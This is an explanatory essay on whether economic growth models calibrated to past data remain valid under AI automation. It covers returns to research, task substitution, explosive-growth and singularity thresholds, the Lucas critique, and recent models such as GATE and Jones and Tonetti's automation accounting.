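# Do growth models fitted to past data still hold when AI automates research and production?

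## The growth equation, how it is calibrated, and when an estimated relationship breaks

Growth economics studies why output per person rises over decades, and economists now use its models to forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to the economy. US output per person has grown steadily, at around 2% a year, for the past 150 years (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). People did the research and most of the work in those years, and economists chose the numbers in their models to match this growth. If AI takes over part of research and production, some of those numbers may no longer hold.

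### Output, ideas and research

In standard growth models, output depends on capital (machines, buildings, computers), labour and technology. Capital and labour are rival, since a machine in use at one factory cannot be used at another at the same time. Technology, written A, is the stock of ideas, which are nonrival. Jones gives the example of spreadsheet code, which a million workers can use at the same time once somebody has written it. Economists cannot observe A directly, so they measure total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that increases in capital and labour do not explain.

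Ideas come from research. The equation that links the two, the idea production function, is

change in A = constant × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where R is research input, at first simply the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much progress rises when more of them work at once; it falls below 1 when they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast progress gets harder as technology advances. (Some papers write φ for 1 − β.) Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

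growth of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

Jones finds the aggregate US data roughly consistent with a β of 3 if λ is 1. At those values, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a given number of researchers can produce to an eighth, so keeping the growth rate constant takes eight times as many researchers.

Now suppose that A and R each grow at a constant rate, the state that economists call a balanced growth path. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be too. R^λ rises at λ times the growth of R, A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth of A, and the two have to cancel. Hence

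growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R = r × growth of R

The ratio r, the return to research, is the long-run percentage rise in technology from a 1% rise in research input. This kind of model is semi-endogenous, meaning that steady growth needs ever more research input. In Jones's version, a fixed fraction of the population does research, so long-run growth depends on population growth. AI matters so much here because firms can build machines far faster than a population can raise and train scientists.

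### Calibration, and a worked example

Calibrating a model means choosing its parameters so that it reproduces measured facts about the past. To calibrate the idea production function, researchers measure the growth of technology and of research input, assume a value for λ, and solve for β. Jones's account of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is an example. Chip density grew by about 35% a year for some fifty years, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, or roughly 6% a year. If λ is 1, β is 6 divided by 35, close to the 0.2 that Jones reports. That makes r about 5 for chips, compared with a third for the US economy as a whole. These values don't contradict each other, because chip density and TFP measure different things, but they do show that r is not a universal constant.

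For the whole economy, research input has grown by about 4% a year, and r is about 0.32, estimated from US data like those behind Jones's one third. Their product is TFP growth of about 1.3% a year. If AI made research input grow by 40% a year, the same equation would give about 13%. Output would grow faster than TFP because people reinvest part of it in capital. If capital earns a third of income, 13% TFP growth supports output growth of about 19%. These projections assume that r stays at 0.32 when research input growth rises from 4% to 40%, which may not be true.

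Even if it does, growth would take time to reach 13%, because the formula gives its long-run rate. With λ at 1, TFP growth would reach 5.8% after five years and 11% after ten. Halving both λ and β leaves r at 0.32 and fits the past equally well, but TFP growth would then reach only 3% after five years and 5.8% after ten. Steady historical growth determines the ratio of the two exponents but not their individual values, so forecasts for the next decade can differ by about a factor of two even when they share the same r and fit past data equally well.

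Past growth was not perfectly balanced either. Jones attributes only around 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth. He attributes the rest to more schooling, a better allocation of people and resources, and a rising share of the world's people in research. None of these trends can continue forever. The data therefore come from years that only approximate balanced growth, the state in which the formula is exact. Some economies may never settle into that state. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar model can swing between high and low innovation forever if existing knowledge makes new ideas hard enough to find, though it calls its parameter values for this case a theoretical stress test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring r away from balanced growth among the work still to be done.

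Standard models also assume that λ is constant at any scale, so that doubling the number of effective researchers speeds progress by the same proportion whether there are a million of them or a trillion. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, calls this extrapolation implausible because extra researchers help only as far as somebody can split the work into useful pieces and combine the results. The essay still says that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

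### Tasks and bottlenecks

So far R has been a single quantity, but research and production each consist of many tasks, which machines take over a few at a time. The automated share, f, is the fraction of tasks in a sector that machines or AI perform. How much a partly automated sector gains depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another.

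In a hypothetical laboratory, people do two equally important tasks, choosing candidate drugs and running trials on them. The output of each task and of the laboratory starts at 1. AI then takes over the choosing, so f is one half, and does 100 times as much of it. If the tasks cannot replace each other at all (σ = 0), the laboratory's output stays at 1 because it runs no more trials than before. At σ = 0.5, output rises to about 2 and cannot pass 2 however much choosing the AI does. At σ = 1 it rises to 10, and at σ = 2 to about 30. If AI also does 100 times as many trials, f is 1 and output is 100 for any value of σ.

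When σ is below 1, then, the scarcest task limits output. Estimates of σ between tasks differ, but in their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) take today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the whole economy to be no greater than one. They treat AI as "transformative" if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. In a model with only capital and labour, this means that the elasticity parameter rises above one, whereas a model with tasks can represent the same change as a rise in f, with σ unchanged. Whether AI "changes the parameters" therefore depends partly on how finely the model divides the economy, and some of the disagreement among economists comes from this difference between models.

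### Two meanings of "explosive"

Economists use "explosive growth" in two senses. Here it means world output growing by 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, output doubles in a little over two and a half years, but the rate can stay at 30% indefinitely. The other sense is a finite-time explosion, in which growth follows an equation that makes it accelerate until output becomes infinite at a definite date. No real economy can do that, so something the model leaves out must stop the acceleration by then.

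The second kind comes from feedback. Suppose that AI does all the research and that research input rises in proportion to technology itself, because better technology means more and better AI researchers. Putting A in place of R in the growth equation gives

growth of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is smaller than β, so that r is below 1, each round of progress yields less than the one before and growth slows. If r is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. For example, if growth starts at 10% a year and λ − β is 0.5, technology becomes infinite after 20 years.

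Growth that accelerates towards infinity must pass 30% a year, but it can take centuries to get there. If the same equation starts at 2% a year with λ − β equal to 0.1, growth becomes infinite after 500 years. It is only 2.5% after a century and reaches 30% after about 467 years. Growth can also stay at 30% a year without a finite-time explosion. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines can do all the work but land is fixed and earns 5% of income. Its steady growth rate is the growth rate of technology divided by land's share, so if technology improves by 1.5% a year, output grows by 30% a year indefinitely. Before automation, with capital earning a third of income, the corresponding formula gives a little over 2%.

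The literature does not consistently distinguish very fast growth from a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek use "explosive growth" for expansion through machines that build machines. In their simplest case, this growth is exponential as long as the machines do not improve. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call growth explosive when feedback loops overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. Progress in one research sector makes research in another more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Annual growth would rise well above 30% before then, but a forecast of 30% growth does not imply a singularity.

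### When estimated relationships break

Every number above depends on an estimate from past data, and economists have argued since the 1930s about when such estimates hold under new conditions. Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist, had fitted a system of equations to business-cycle data for the League of Nations. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch responded in a 1938 memorandum. *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (1995) prints it with Tinbergen's reply. Frisch thought the work was perhaps the most important recent advance in its field, but he denied that it tested any theory, because Tinbergen had more or less assumed that his fitted curves were the same kind of thing as the relations in the theory.

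Frisch called the property in doubt autonomy. One participant in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* explains that a parameter is autonomous if it stays the same when other things change. Trygve Haavelmo, who took the idea from Frisch, illustrated it in 1944 with a car. Test drives on a flat, dry road will show a very accurate relation between the position of the pedal and the top speed. A driver can rely on that relation until the road tilts or a part wears out, but the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold after those changes. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and a relation derived from others is at most as autonomous as they are, and usually less. The balanced growth result is derived in this way. It requires the idea production function to hold and both growth rates to be constant, so it can fail even when the function still holds.

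Economists now call a parameter structural if it stays the same when circumstances or inputs change, and reduced-form if it may shift with them. The best-known warning against confusing the two is the economist Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which criticized the use of large statistical models to compare government policies. Those models varied the policy but held the behaviour of households and firms fixed. Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends on what they expect, and that a new policy changes what they expect, so the coefficients that describe their behaviour change too.

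One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for investment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of tax policy on equipment purchases by assuming that firms took every tax change to be permanent. Lucas worked out that firms that knew the credit came and went would buy while it lasted. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, switching it on had about 4.5 times the effect that the permanent-credit method gives, though Lucas expected more realistic delays to shrink the ratio somewhat.

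Lucas's model of inflation and output offers an example closer to the problem of r. In the data, output tends to be high when inflation is unexpectedly high, and governments hoped to exploit this relation. In the model, its slope is the product of two numbers. One reflects how readily producers can shift work from one year to another, which depends on technology and tastes and should be fairly stable. The other reflects how much producers interpret a rise in their own price as a real gain in demand, when it may be general inflation. This second number falls when policy makes the price level more erratic. Economists can estimate only the product from past data. If they treat it as structural, their predictions will be right under the old policy and wrong under the new one, and a good fit to the past data won't reveal the problem. An estimate of r could have the same flaw if it mixes how hard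 the next idea is to find with facts about the people who have looked for ideas so far.

Lucas wrote about policy and expectations, so applying his critique to AI extends it. In a footnote he treated technological change as a separate source of drift in the parameters of production. His point that a close fit under one regime is weak evidence about another still applies, but his mechanism does not, because the difficulty of the next discovery hardly depends on what researchers expect a government to do. Anyone who claims that AI will shift r needs a different mechanism and evidence for it. Lucas's remedy was to estimate how the parameters themselves vary with the regime. Here that would mean estimating r at different values of f, but until recently there was almost no variation in f of the kind that AI brings.

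Economists who use these equations have taken four positions on whether they will hold under AI. Some think the estimated relationships will stay valid and AI will change only the inputs. Some think the historical record already shows what further automation will do, because machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries. Others argue that AI changes the parameters themselves, because estimates based on human researchers and workers reflect those people as much as the technology. And some doubt that any model calibrated to growth of 2 or 3% a year, whatever its parameters, can be trusted when growth is ten times faster.

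## The view that the estimated relationships hold and only the inputs change

Economists who take this view keep the idea production function and the exponents that fit past data, but replace workers and researchers with machines. In most versions, growth accelerates far beyond anything on record. They do not think that 150 years of steady growth are evidence against this result, because nobody in those years could build more workers.

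### Labour that money can buy

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, bases the argument on whether an input is accumulable, meaning that higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because firms spend part of their earnings on new machines. Labour used to be accumulable too, because more output fed more people. Those people had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880 this feedback stopped in the richest countries, where families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output raised living standards instead of population. Davidson thinks this is the main reason growth stopped accelerating.

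If AI could do any job, investment could increase the supply of labour again. More ideas would raise output, the extra output would be invested in more AI workers, and those workers would find more ideas. In this argument, ideas can keep getting harder to find, because research input would grow fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty.

Most long-range forecasts exclude the possibility that AI will change the inputs to growth. Davidson looked at papers that project world output to 2100 and found that most assumed a constant rate of technological progress. All of them took the size of the workforce from outside the model, often from United Nations projections. Davidson puts about 75% on the semi-endogenous explanation of modern growth, in which progress depends on a growing number of researchers. This kind of model predicts slower growth this century as population growth slows.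 But if the researchers are AI systems that can be manufactured, it predicts explosive growth with realistic parameters.

Davidson partly accepts that he is claiming "this time is different", since he expects research on AI to yield far more than the average research of the past century. But he also thinks AI would bring back an old pattern, in which the labour force grows with output. Whether that would make growth accelerate again depends on why it stopped accelerating around 1880. If ideas suddenly became much harder to find, a labour force that grows with output might not be enough. Davidson tested several growth models and found that, despite the diminishing returns we observe, growth would have kept accelerating in the 20th century if population had kept rising with output. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those models already include the feedback loop whose importance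 is in question. He accepts that it is reasonable to remain unsure.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put numbers on the loop. Suppose that machines do all the work, so that output depends only on technology A and capital K, which now includes the AI workers:

output = A × K^b

The exponent b measures how much output rises when capital rises. Let both capital and research spending keep pace with output. If output rises by 1%, capital adds b% to the next round of output and research eventually adds r%. Growth accelerates if the two add up to more than the original 1%:

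r + b > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for r of about 0.32 for the US economy, so b has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. The usual argument for a higher b is that copying every factory together with all its workers should double output, which makes b equal to 1. Before automation, an investor could copy only the factory, and b was capital's share of income, about a third. That made r + b roughly 0.65, which was too low. Both calculations use the same r and differ only in what money can buy.

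This makes the argument less sensitive to r than to b. If b is 1, growth accelerates at any positive r, so halving the estimate of r slows the acceleration but does not prevent it. Land, energy or jobs that only people can do would pull b below 1, and whether growth accelerates would then depend on the size of r.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could reach 30% a year without any technological progress. Here AI workers and ordinary capital produce output with constant returns, so doubling both exactly doubles output. What matters is how cheaply people can add AI workers. Using US figures for output, capital and the labour force, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% if

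cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. To estimate the cost, they take a best guess of the computation that a human brain performs, about 10^15 operations a second, and price it at the cost of machine learning hardware. This gives $15,000 per worker, and a saving rate of 20% is then enough. Many Western countries have saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved far more.

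But $15,000 is right at the threshold for a saving rate of 20%. By the same formula, growth would be about 18% if an AI worker cost $30,000 and only 6% at $150,000. The calculation also assumes that software will use computation as efficiently as the brain does, and that AI workers wear out at much less than 30% a year. So the calculation makes explosive growth plausible but doesn't show that it is likely. Delays in investment matter less, since growth fell only a little when Erdil and Besiroglu spread the effect of each investment over several years.

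Both works treat their conclusions as uncertain. Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%. This estimate combines a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not, and they warn against confidence because the forecast applies economic models to conditions in which nobody has tested them. Both estimates are far above those in the expert survey that Davidson cites, in which every respondent thought it 90% likely that output per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The organisers had shown respondents growth data for 1900 to 2000 but had not mentioned AI as a possible cause of faster growth.

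*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to research alone. Global research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. The paper estimates that AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. The computation used in the largest training runs has risen about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three a year. The paper argues that once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will grow at closer to AI's rate, and the world could see a century of technological progress in a decade.

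If r stays fixed, research input must grow by 40% a year, as in the earlier example, to produce ten times the usual progress. AI labour has been growing much faster than that, so its growth could slow considerably and still be sufficient. But that growth must last until AI can substitute for human researchers, and research requires more than cognitive labour. The paper predicts smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

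### Two loops and a threshold

The arguments so far mostly assume that AI replaces people completely. In May 2026 Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek asked how much automation would be enough, and in which parts of the economy. They separate four activities: the production of goods and services, research on software, research on computer hardware, and the general research that raises TFP. Each has its own automated share, f_Y, f_S, f_H and f_A, and each kind of research has its own return, r_S, r_H and r_A. Growth explodes if

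f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + r_A f_A/(1−α) > 1

where α is capital's share of income and 1−α is labour's.

Two feedback loops produce this condition. In the technological loop, better software gets more work out of each chip and better hardware provides more computation per dollar, so AI can do more research on software and hardware. In the economic loop, more AI labour produces more goods, and part of the extra income pays for more chips.

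To see where the terms come from, start with a 1% rise in AI labour and follow it through each activity. (All of these are long-run effects, since r is a long-run return.)

- In software research, AI performs a share f_S of the tasks, so research input rises by f_S% and software improves by r_S f_S%.
- In hardware research, the same reasoning gives r_H f_H%.
- In production, labour input rises by f_Y%. Labour earns only part of income, so output at first rises by less than that, but people reinvest some of the gain in buildings and machines until output is up by the full f_Y%.
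- General research raises TFP by r_A f_A%. Reinvestment magnifies this gain too, which is why the formula divides it by 1−α.

Better software, better hardware and higher output each increase the stock of AI labour proportionally. If the four effects of an initial 1% increase add up to more than 1%, each increase causes a larger one and growth accelerates. If they add up to less, each increase is smaller than the last and the effect fades.

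Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set r_S at 1, r_H at 5, r_A at 0.32 and labour's share at 0.6, with the returns estimated from past progress in each field. The weight on f_A is then 0.32 divided by 0.6, or 0.53, and the thresholds follow by division.

| Where AI automates tasks | Sum of the weights | Automated share needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four activities equally | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
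| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | about 100% |

Hardware research accounts for two thirds of the total weight in the first row, so the low thresholds depend mainly on the remarkable past record of chip improvement. If chips become harder to improve than that record implies, the thresholds rise. Automating general research cannot cause an explosion by itself, since even full automation adds only 0.53 to the sum. Fully automating production alone brings the sum to exactly 1. Trammell and Korinek describe this borderline case, in which machines build machines without getting any better. Growth then stays exponential, but automating any research as well pushes the sum above 1.

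A threshold of 13% or 20% is easy to misread as one the world has nearly reached or already passed. The model sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 1. In that case, if each input earns what it contributes, the automated share also equals AI's share of the total bill for labour, human and artificial. Twenty per cent automation of hardware research would mean that a fifth of that bill went to AI. Engineers consulting an AI system during a fifth of their working day would not be enough. Even on this reading, some of the acceleration should already be visible if chip design software counts as automation, because designers have relied on computers for decades.

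The thresholds also depend on setting σ to 1. With a lower σ, the tasks left to people would increasingly hold back the automated ones, and a small automated share couldn't sustain an explosion.

### From the threshold to a date

The condition shows whether growth accelerates but not how soon the acceleration would be noticeable, so Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran simulations. The six-year singularity mentioned earlier, from full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, corresponds to a sum of 1.33. In the simulations, automating 15% of every activity leads to a singularity in 16 years, and automating 20% leads to one in nine. The sum for 20% is 1.51, higher than in the software case, yet the singularity comes three years later. The date depends on the initial speed of each feedback loop as well as on whether the loops together exceed the threshold.

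These dates are less certain than the thresholds because data on past growth can determine r but not λ and β separately. In the simplest case, with a single kind of technology and a given initial growth rate, halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but doubles the time to the singularity. An economist could therefore accept every value of r in the paper and still reject its six-year figure.

The simulations also assume that automation jumps once and then stays fixed. The sudden jump brings the acceleration forward, but leaving out further automation has the opposite effect, since automation would presumably continue after the first 5%. The shares of resources that go to research also stay constant, although firms would have good reason to change them once research became so profitable. The simulations use investment rates of 41% and 25% of output, which the paper calls unrealistic. Lower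 investment would slow the economic loop, because that loop works by turning income into chips and machines.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) raises a different objection, which concerns the singularity itself. He points out that models of this family make the speed of progress depend on a power of the level of technology, A. With that kind of equation, if growth keeps accelerating, A must become infinite at a definite date. But if the growth rate of A rises with the logarithm of A instead, growth eventually exceeds any given rate, while A stays finite on every date. Economists usually choose the power form because it is convenient and flexible. They can hardly use data from an economy that grew at a steady 2% to judge whether that form is right for an economy that grows at 50%.

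Ord's physical explanation is the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Suppose the first generation of AI takes twelve months to build the second, which takes six months to build the third, and the time keeps halving. Infinitely many steps fit into two years. If each step takes at least a month, only five fit, and capability is still finite at the end, however large each improvement was. Training models, designing chips and building factories all take time, so some minimum seems likely. Proponents of the models can accept most of this, since growth could be far above 30% a year before the loop reached its minimum time. The argument therefore weakens the forecast of a singularity much more than the forecast of explosive growth.

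### GATE, a model with complementary tasks

Epoch AI's model GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) drops some of these simplifications. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked parts. The first turns investment into computing power, with separate equations for progress in hardware and software. These equations have the same form as the idea production function, and the return to hardware research is about 5.2, estimated from graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2022. The second turns computing power into automation. Larger training runs allow AI to perform more kinds of task, and more computation for running the models provides more digital workers for each task. The third is a standard model of the whole economy, in which labour and capital produce output and part of that output is reinvested in chips and research.

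Unlike the 2026 model, GATE treats tasks as complements. Its default corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, so tasks that AI cannot yet perform limit the value of those it can. GATE also caps progress. By default, for example, hardware can become at most 100,000 times more cost-effective than in 2025. Rapidly expanding the stock of chips or other capital costs extra. GATE also holds TFP constant, which excludes any contribution from general research. The technical paper says that this may make the results too conservative. TFP was held constant partly because letting AI raise it would, for many parameter values, have produced growth towards infinity, which the model's solution method could not easily handle.

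Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that economic growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. They had expected explosive growth near full automation and were surprised by such large effects so early.

Growth in the early surge comes mostly from the speed at which AI takes over new tasks, and it would fade if automation stopped at 30% of tasks. With σ at 0.6, even an unlimited supply of AI on those tasks raises the economy's total labour input only about 2.5-fold, assuming that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Output can eventually rise by the same factor, and five years of growth at 20% would use up that gain. Lasting explosive growth requires automation to continue until human labour no longer limits output, after which output can grow with the stock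 of machines. GATE therefore supports the accumulable-labour argument for full automation, but it does not confirm that an automated share of 13% would be enough.

Potlogea and Ho then tried to slow growth in the model. They let AI developers miss part of the social benefit of their research, made investors unsure whether AI would ever automate more than 30% of tasks, and prevented displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three changes, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the 20th century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

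The timing is much less believable. GATE's default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Much of the reason is investment. In GATE, a single imaginary planner, rather than separate firms and investors, decides how much to invest to maximise the value of consumption over time. For 2025 the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI, around 24% of world output. The technical paper puts the world's gross saving at about 27% of output, so nearly all of it would have gone to AI. Potlogea and Ho contrast the $25 trillion with the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Adding the missed benefits and the uncertainty to the model lowers the planner's spending only to about 15% of output.

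Potlogea and Ho list several possible reasons for the gap, including future regulation, taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work and plain caution, but they cannot say which matters most. They also allow that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. This is a problem for the whole position because r describes what research effort achieves, not how much effort anybody will pay for. The relationship between research and technology could hold exactly as estimated while the inputs grew far more slowly than these models assume. They nonetheless raised their estimate of how easily AI could speed up growth. They now think that probabilities below 1% and above 99% are equally hard to justify for growth above 30% a year by the end of the century.

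## The view that past automation already shows what AI will do

GATE's 23% growth in 2027 would be unlike anything in the historical record. Some economists regard that record as the best evidence available. Jones (2025) describes AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation, after textile looms, steam engines, electric power and computers. If he is right, the effects of automation are already in the data, and economists can measure them before forecasting.

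### Great inventions, steady growth

Electricity transformed factories and cities in the fifty years after Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s. The past 150 years also brought the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet. None of these inventions seems to have changed the long-run growth rate of the US economy. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, opens its account of Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) with this observation. Some of these inventions also automated parts of research, for example by improving scientific instruments. So the feedback between ideas and automation was already operating while growth stayed near 2%.

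Computers are the most striking case. A desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet economic growth has continued as before, and the share of income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000. Somebody who had known in 1970 how powerful computers would become might well have predicted that most workers would soon be obsolete.

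One explanation is that growth would have slowed without these inventions, because ideas get harder to find. Electricity and computers may have kept growth at 2%, and AI may keep it there for a while longer. Jones called this pessimistic but possible in a talk in May 2026. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that no past game-changing technology pushed growth above 3%, so forecasters should need strong evidence before expecting something hugely different.

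The rule is reasonable, but 150 years of data provide less evidence for it than their length suggests. They cover a handful of overlapping technologies, mostly in one country, all of which left people with essential work to do. The data show that a great deal of automation is compatible with 2% growth, but machines have never taken over the last tasks that people do, so we can't learn from the data what happens when they do.

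In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones offered a reason why powerful inventions might leave growth unchanged. They treated AI as the automation of tasks, with the tasks left to people acting as bottlenecks. Growth could still explode in their model if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, added machines that improve over time. Capital's share of income rises when a machine takes over a new task. When a machine gets better at a task it already does, that task becomes cheaper, and capital's share falls if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. If the two effects offset each other, automation can continue for decades while growth and the division of income stay roughly constant.

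### What happens when a firm switches to a machine

These models showed what automation could do, but not how much of past growth it had caused. Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti set out to measure that in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, an industry's output requires many tasks that cannot easily replace each other (they set σ at 0.3), but within a single task, a machine can fully replace a worker. Machines and workers each have their own productivity at every task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

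Suppose a worker does a task for $20, and the cost of doing it by machine falls gradually to $20. The firm saves nothing on the day it switches, because it would have switched earlier if the machine had already been cheaper. Automating a task therefore adds nothing to TFP at the margin. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker. If it improves 3.6% a year faster, the machine will do the task for about $19.30 a year later, when a worker would still cost $20, and the gap will keep widening.

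The result holds only if costs change smoothly. A new machine that costs half as much as a worker when it is introduced produces an immediate gain, and AI systems that suddenly become able to do a task might do the same.

How much of past growth was "due to automation" depends on how long a machine's later improvement counts as an effect of the switch to that machine. If none of it counts, automation contributed nothing. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms, which depends on how long Apple counts as new. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, puts automation's contribution at around half.

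### How much faster machines improve

Because switching adds nothing by itself, TFP growth in the model has only two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' lead)

The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than workers improve at theirs, in percentage points a year. The baseline covers workers' improvement and every other source of TFP growth, such as better products.

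In the US private business sector, the effective productivity of labour grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023. Automation raises this figure because the same workforce can concentrate on fewer tasks. Machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the model, each 1% of tasks automated raises labour's effective productivity by 1/(1−σ), or 1.43%, so automation added about 2.4 points a year. Without automation, labour's effective productivity would have fallen by 0.1% a year. TFP nonetheless grew by 1.2% a year, and capital earned 35% of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than workers.

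Jones and Tonetti find a lead in every industry they study, ranging from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers. They find it unsurprising that workers hardly improved, because the official statistics already exclude the effect of better education, and a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate was in 1950.

A parameter fitted to the same data can mislead. In a simple model with only capital and labour, the effective productivity of capital fell by 1% a year over these seven decades, as if machines had been getting worse. In the task model, machines were improving quickly, but firms were spreading them over more and more tasks. The 1% decline depends on how fast f is rising, so an economist who projected it into the future would be treating a reduced-form number as structural.

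The 3.6 points are a lower bound if firms first automate tasks that take more labour than the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti leave testing this assumption to future work, but defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work that is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. For example, people are slow at arithmetic, so it took up a lot of labour, and machines took it over early.

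### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimate automation's long-run contribution by supposing that it stopped in 1950. Machines and workers keep improving at their historical rates, but no more tasks pass from workers to machines. TFP growth in private business then loses 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points a year, or 87% based on unrounded figures.

Most of the loss comes from the fall in capital's share of income. When machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become so cheap that they hardly matter to the total cost of production. Without new tasks for machines, capital's share would have fallen to almost zero by 2023, instead of the actual 42%, and the machines' 3.6-point lead would have added almost nothing to growth. Growth continued because firms kept finding new tasks for fast-improving machines. This supports the pessimistic reading of the record, in which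 each new wave of automation is needed to keep growth from falling.

The losses are smaller elsewhere. The freeze removes 28% of TFP growth in agriculture. Data for the other industries begin in 1987, so the freeze has less time to reduce growth. It removes 57% of TFP growth in motor vehicles, half in both retail trade and software, and 20% in computers.

The exercise assumes that machines would have improved just as fast even if firms had been unable to put them to new uses. Jones and Tonetti concede that this may not be true, since researchers would presumably have worked on other things. They use the 87% as an accounting device, so it doesn't show what would have happened without new automation.

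### Asking ChatGPT how much work machines do

No statistical office records which tasks machines performed in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, they had it list at least 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then had it judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each task. The automated share f is the simple average of these judgments. For private business, it rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

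By this measure, machines already do four fifths of the tasks in American private business, while people still earn 58% of the income. This can happen when the tasks left to people are the scarce ones. But the average also depends on how the list divides up the work. If the list had split management into ten tasks instead of one, f would have been lower in every year and might have grown differently.

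The rest of the accounting depends on how fast f rises. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT reports, automation would explain 1.2 points of labour's productivity growth instead of 2.4. The baseline would rise from −0.1% to 1.1% a year, which is nearly all of TFP growth, and the machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. In the software industry, the lead would become negative. The results also depend on σ, but less so.

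| Assumption, private business | Machines' lead, points a year | TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (main estimate) | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, half the automation rate | 0.1 | not reported |

A loss of 134% means TFP would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the halved rate, but with a lead of 0.1 points, the freeze would remove almost nothing. The claim that most past growth came from automation therefore depends on a language model's judgement. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measure the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to obtain standard errors. This would show whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent, but they could be consistently wrong. An independent check on even one industry would be more useful.

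### What infinite productivity is worth

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to ask what AI could add at most if it became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. Suppose that these tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs. Once they are unlimited and free, they stop holding production back, and the other tasks set the limit. Output is then multiplied by

gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

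Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. At σ = 0.3 the increase would be less than 1%.

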